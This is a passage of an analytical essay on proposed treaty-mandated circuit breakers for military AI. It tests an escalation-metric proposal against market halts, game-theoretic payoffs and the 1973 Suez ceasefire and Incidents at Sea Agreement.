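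Paul Scharre gave the warning mentioned earlier, that battlefields lack fail-safes like a market's circuit breakers, in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He does not say there that building them is impossible. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, who include an Army officer and two former finance professionals, think states could build them.

### A breaker built into every weapon

Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue in their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that requiring a person to approve each action may only delay escalation. A commander with minutes to answer a warning of invasion will tend to accept the machine's advice, and an AI system that aims only to win may recommend escalating even when that would leave both sides worse off.

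Under one proposal, states would first agree on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would then oblige every state to build a circuit breaker into its military AI. If the metric rose too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and by the AI systems that advise commanders. Surveillance would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening.

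The proposal does not include a formula for the metric, but a made-up one shows the difficulty. Suppose the metric is the average hourly growth of the three measures, and the breaker trips at 50%. In one hour an army goes from 1,000 soldiers in action to 2,000, from two sectors to four and from five types of weapon to six. The measures grow by 100%, 100% and 20%, an average of 73%, and the breaker trips. If the army makes the same build-up at a steady rate over four hours, the average is about 14% an hour and the breaker does not trip. A second threshold based on the total size of the fighting would catch this, but any large war would eventually cross it.

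Brown, Gould and Hamilton admit that an aggressor might operate below the threshold. They answer that the metric could cover subtler forms of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. But then somebody has to decide who is defending, and in most wars both sides claim to be. If each side's software decides this separately, both sides may keep firing under the exception for defenders.

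They also accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats in order to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. That may be a good trade-off when a patrol loses a hilltop, but it is a poor one when a country's enemy seizes a port in 20 minutes, trips the breaker and spends the pause digging in. Digging in is not an offensive action, so the breaker would protect the attacker's gain. No treaty body could cancel the capture of the port the way an exchange can cancel a sale made at a penny.

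They also concede that combat has no central control, which they say makes a traditional breaker "impractical and ineffective". The treaty is meant to make up for this, and they cite the success of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its inspectors can count shells and watch a factory close. Software is much harder to inspect, because a state could show inspectors a version with the breaker and load another the next day. Even the chemical weapons ban did not stop Syria, which joined it in 2013. The same body's investigators later found that Syrian forces had gone on using chemical weapons.

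A breaker that stops only AI also lets ordinary artillery keep firing. The side that relies less on AI would lose less in a pause, so it would have a reason to provoke one. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because a market-wide halt applies to human traders as well as computers.

### Why surveillance matters most

Leaving surveillance on is the most promising part of the proposal because it could let each side check that the other has stopped, though the proposal does not develop this reason. The figures below are invented and show the result for one side when the breaker trips.

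| What the two sides do | Nobody can see cheating | Each side sees cheating quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side attacks while the enemy pauses | +20 | −45 |
| This side pauses while the enemy attacks | −100 | −55 |
| Both attack | −50 | −50 |

If nobody can see cheating, attacking is better whatever the enemy does, so both sides attack and both lose 50, which is the trap Defense One describes. If each side can see cheating quickly, it can resume fighting before it loses much, and a surprise attack no longer gives an advantage. Pausing is then the better choice for any side that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the enemy will pause too, so the breaker still requires some trust, but far less.

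The pause has to be long enough for people to check and short enough that neither side fears falling behind. Brown, Gould and Hamilton would leave surveillance running, including target acquisition, so both sides could spend the pause choosing what to hit next, and the fighting might resume more intensely than before. Market halts don't have this drawback. Stopping the flow of targets to weapons would reduce the danger, but each side would find it hard to verify that the other had done so.

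### The ceasefire of October 1973

Enemies have long tried to halt at the same time without software. The end of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours is a good test because it involved a ceasefire, a hotline and an incidents-at-sea agreement within a few days.

On 22 October the United Nations Security Council called on both sides to stop firing within 12 hours. By then Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and were close to cutting off the Egyptian Third Army. The fighting continued past the deadline, each side blamed the other, and by 24 October the Israelis had surrounded the Third Army. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had been in Israel for talks on 22 October. His government had helped to draft the ceasefire, but according to the American record of the talks, he told the Israelis that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight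 while he was flying home.

| What a market halt relies on | The American market in March 2020 | The Suez front in October 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | Exchanges could refuse every order | The Security Council could call for a halt but had no troops there to enforce it |
| Shared data | Everyone saw the same index | No observers had recorded where the armies stood at the deadline |
| Everyone bound alike | All shares stopped together | The order bound both armies, but the one that was advancing gained from delay |
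| Reversible actions | Exchanges cancelled late trades | The Council asked both armies to go back, and they did not |

When the Council asked both armies on 23 October to return to their positions of the day before, they had no shared data and could not agree on what those positions were, which made the other problems harder to fix. The deadline also gave an army with one more road to cut a strong reason to hurry, rather as a threshold does for traders who can see it coming.

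Moscow and Washington had a direct line for crises, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it on 23 October to complain about the Israeli advance. The message arrived quickly but did not stop the advance or establish who had broken the ceasefire. The next day Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world. A hotline helps more when both sides want to stop and have misunderstood each other than when one side is gaining by continuing.

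The ceasefire finally held after 25 October, when the Council created a peacekeeping force and the United States pressed Israel to stop. So a working halt needed neutral troops on the ground and a supplier with power over the winning side. Arranging this took about four days, while the E-mini pause took effect instantly because the exchange had designed it beforehand.

Meanwhile about 150 American and Soviet naval vessels were manoeuvring near each other in the Mediterranean. Their governments had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after a series of collisions and near misses. It forbade ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships, and required captains to signal their intentions. Soviet ships still shadowed American carriers and rehearsed attacks on them, but neither fleet fired on the other. Nobody can prove the agreement was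 the reason, since both governments also wanted to avoid a war.

This agreement is more like the price bands on single shares than a market-wide halt. It ruled out certain dangerous acts in advance, so no authority had to step in during a crisis. A captain could see a breach for himself and gained little by committing one. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. Such rules could set a minimum distance between armed drones, or ban firing automatically at a drone that is only watching. They would require much less of rival states than a shared escalation metric does. But they would apply mainly before a war, and would do little once two armies were trying to destroy each other.

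### Fast reactions and slow failures

A breaker can easily miss losses that build up over days or months. Vereckey notes that the American market-wide breaker tripped only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, in October 1997. It therefore did not trip while LTCM lost most of its capital in 1998, or while computer-run share funds lost money together in August 2007. Similarly, an offensive that fails steadily with the same forces on the same front would score zero on the invented escalation metric.

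When a circuit breaker trips, it stops sound and unsound strategies alike. The halts of March 2020 gave investors 15 minutes to think, but no new evidence about whether a particular fund's model still worked. A commander would learn just as little about an opaque plan from a pause triggered by the enemy's drones. To judge the plan, the commander would still need its own predictions and an independent office to score them.

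A mutual halt can nevertheless change the decision, because it can raise the halt value. In the river campaign described earlier, stopping midway was worth 10 points, and continuing after two failed predictions was worth 14. If a ceasefire raised the halt value to 40 by letting the army stay where it was and receive supplies, the commander should accept it, although without one the right choice was to continue.

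The enemy has the least reason to offer such terms when the army most needs them. In late October 1973, Egypt's Third Army was surrounded and short of water, and Israel let food, water and medicine through only under heavy American pressure.
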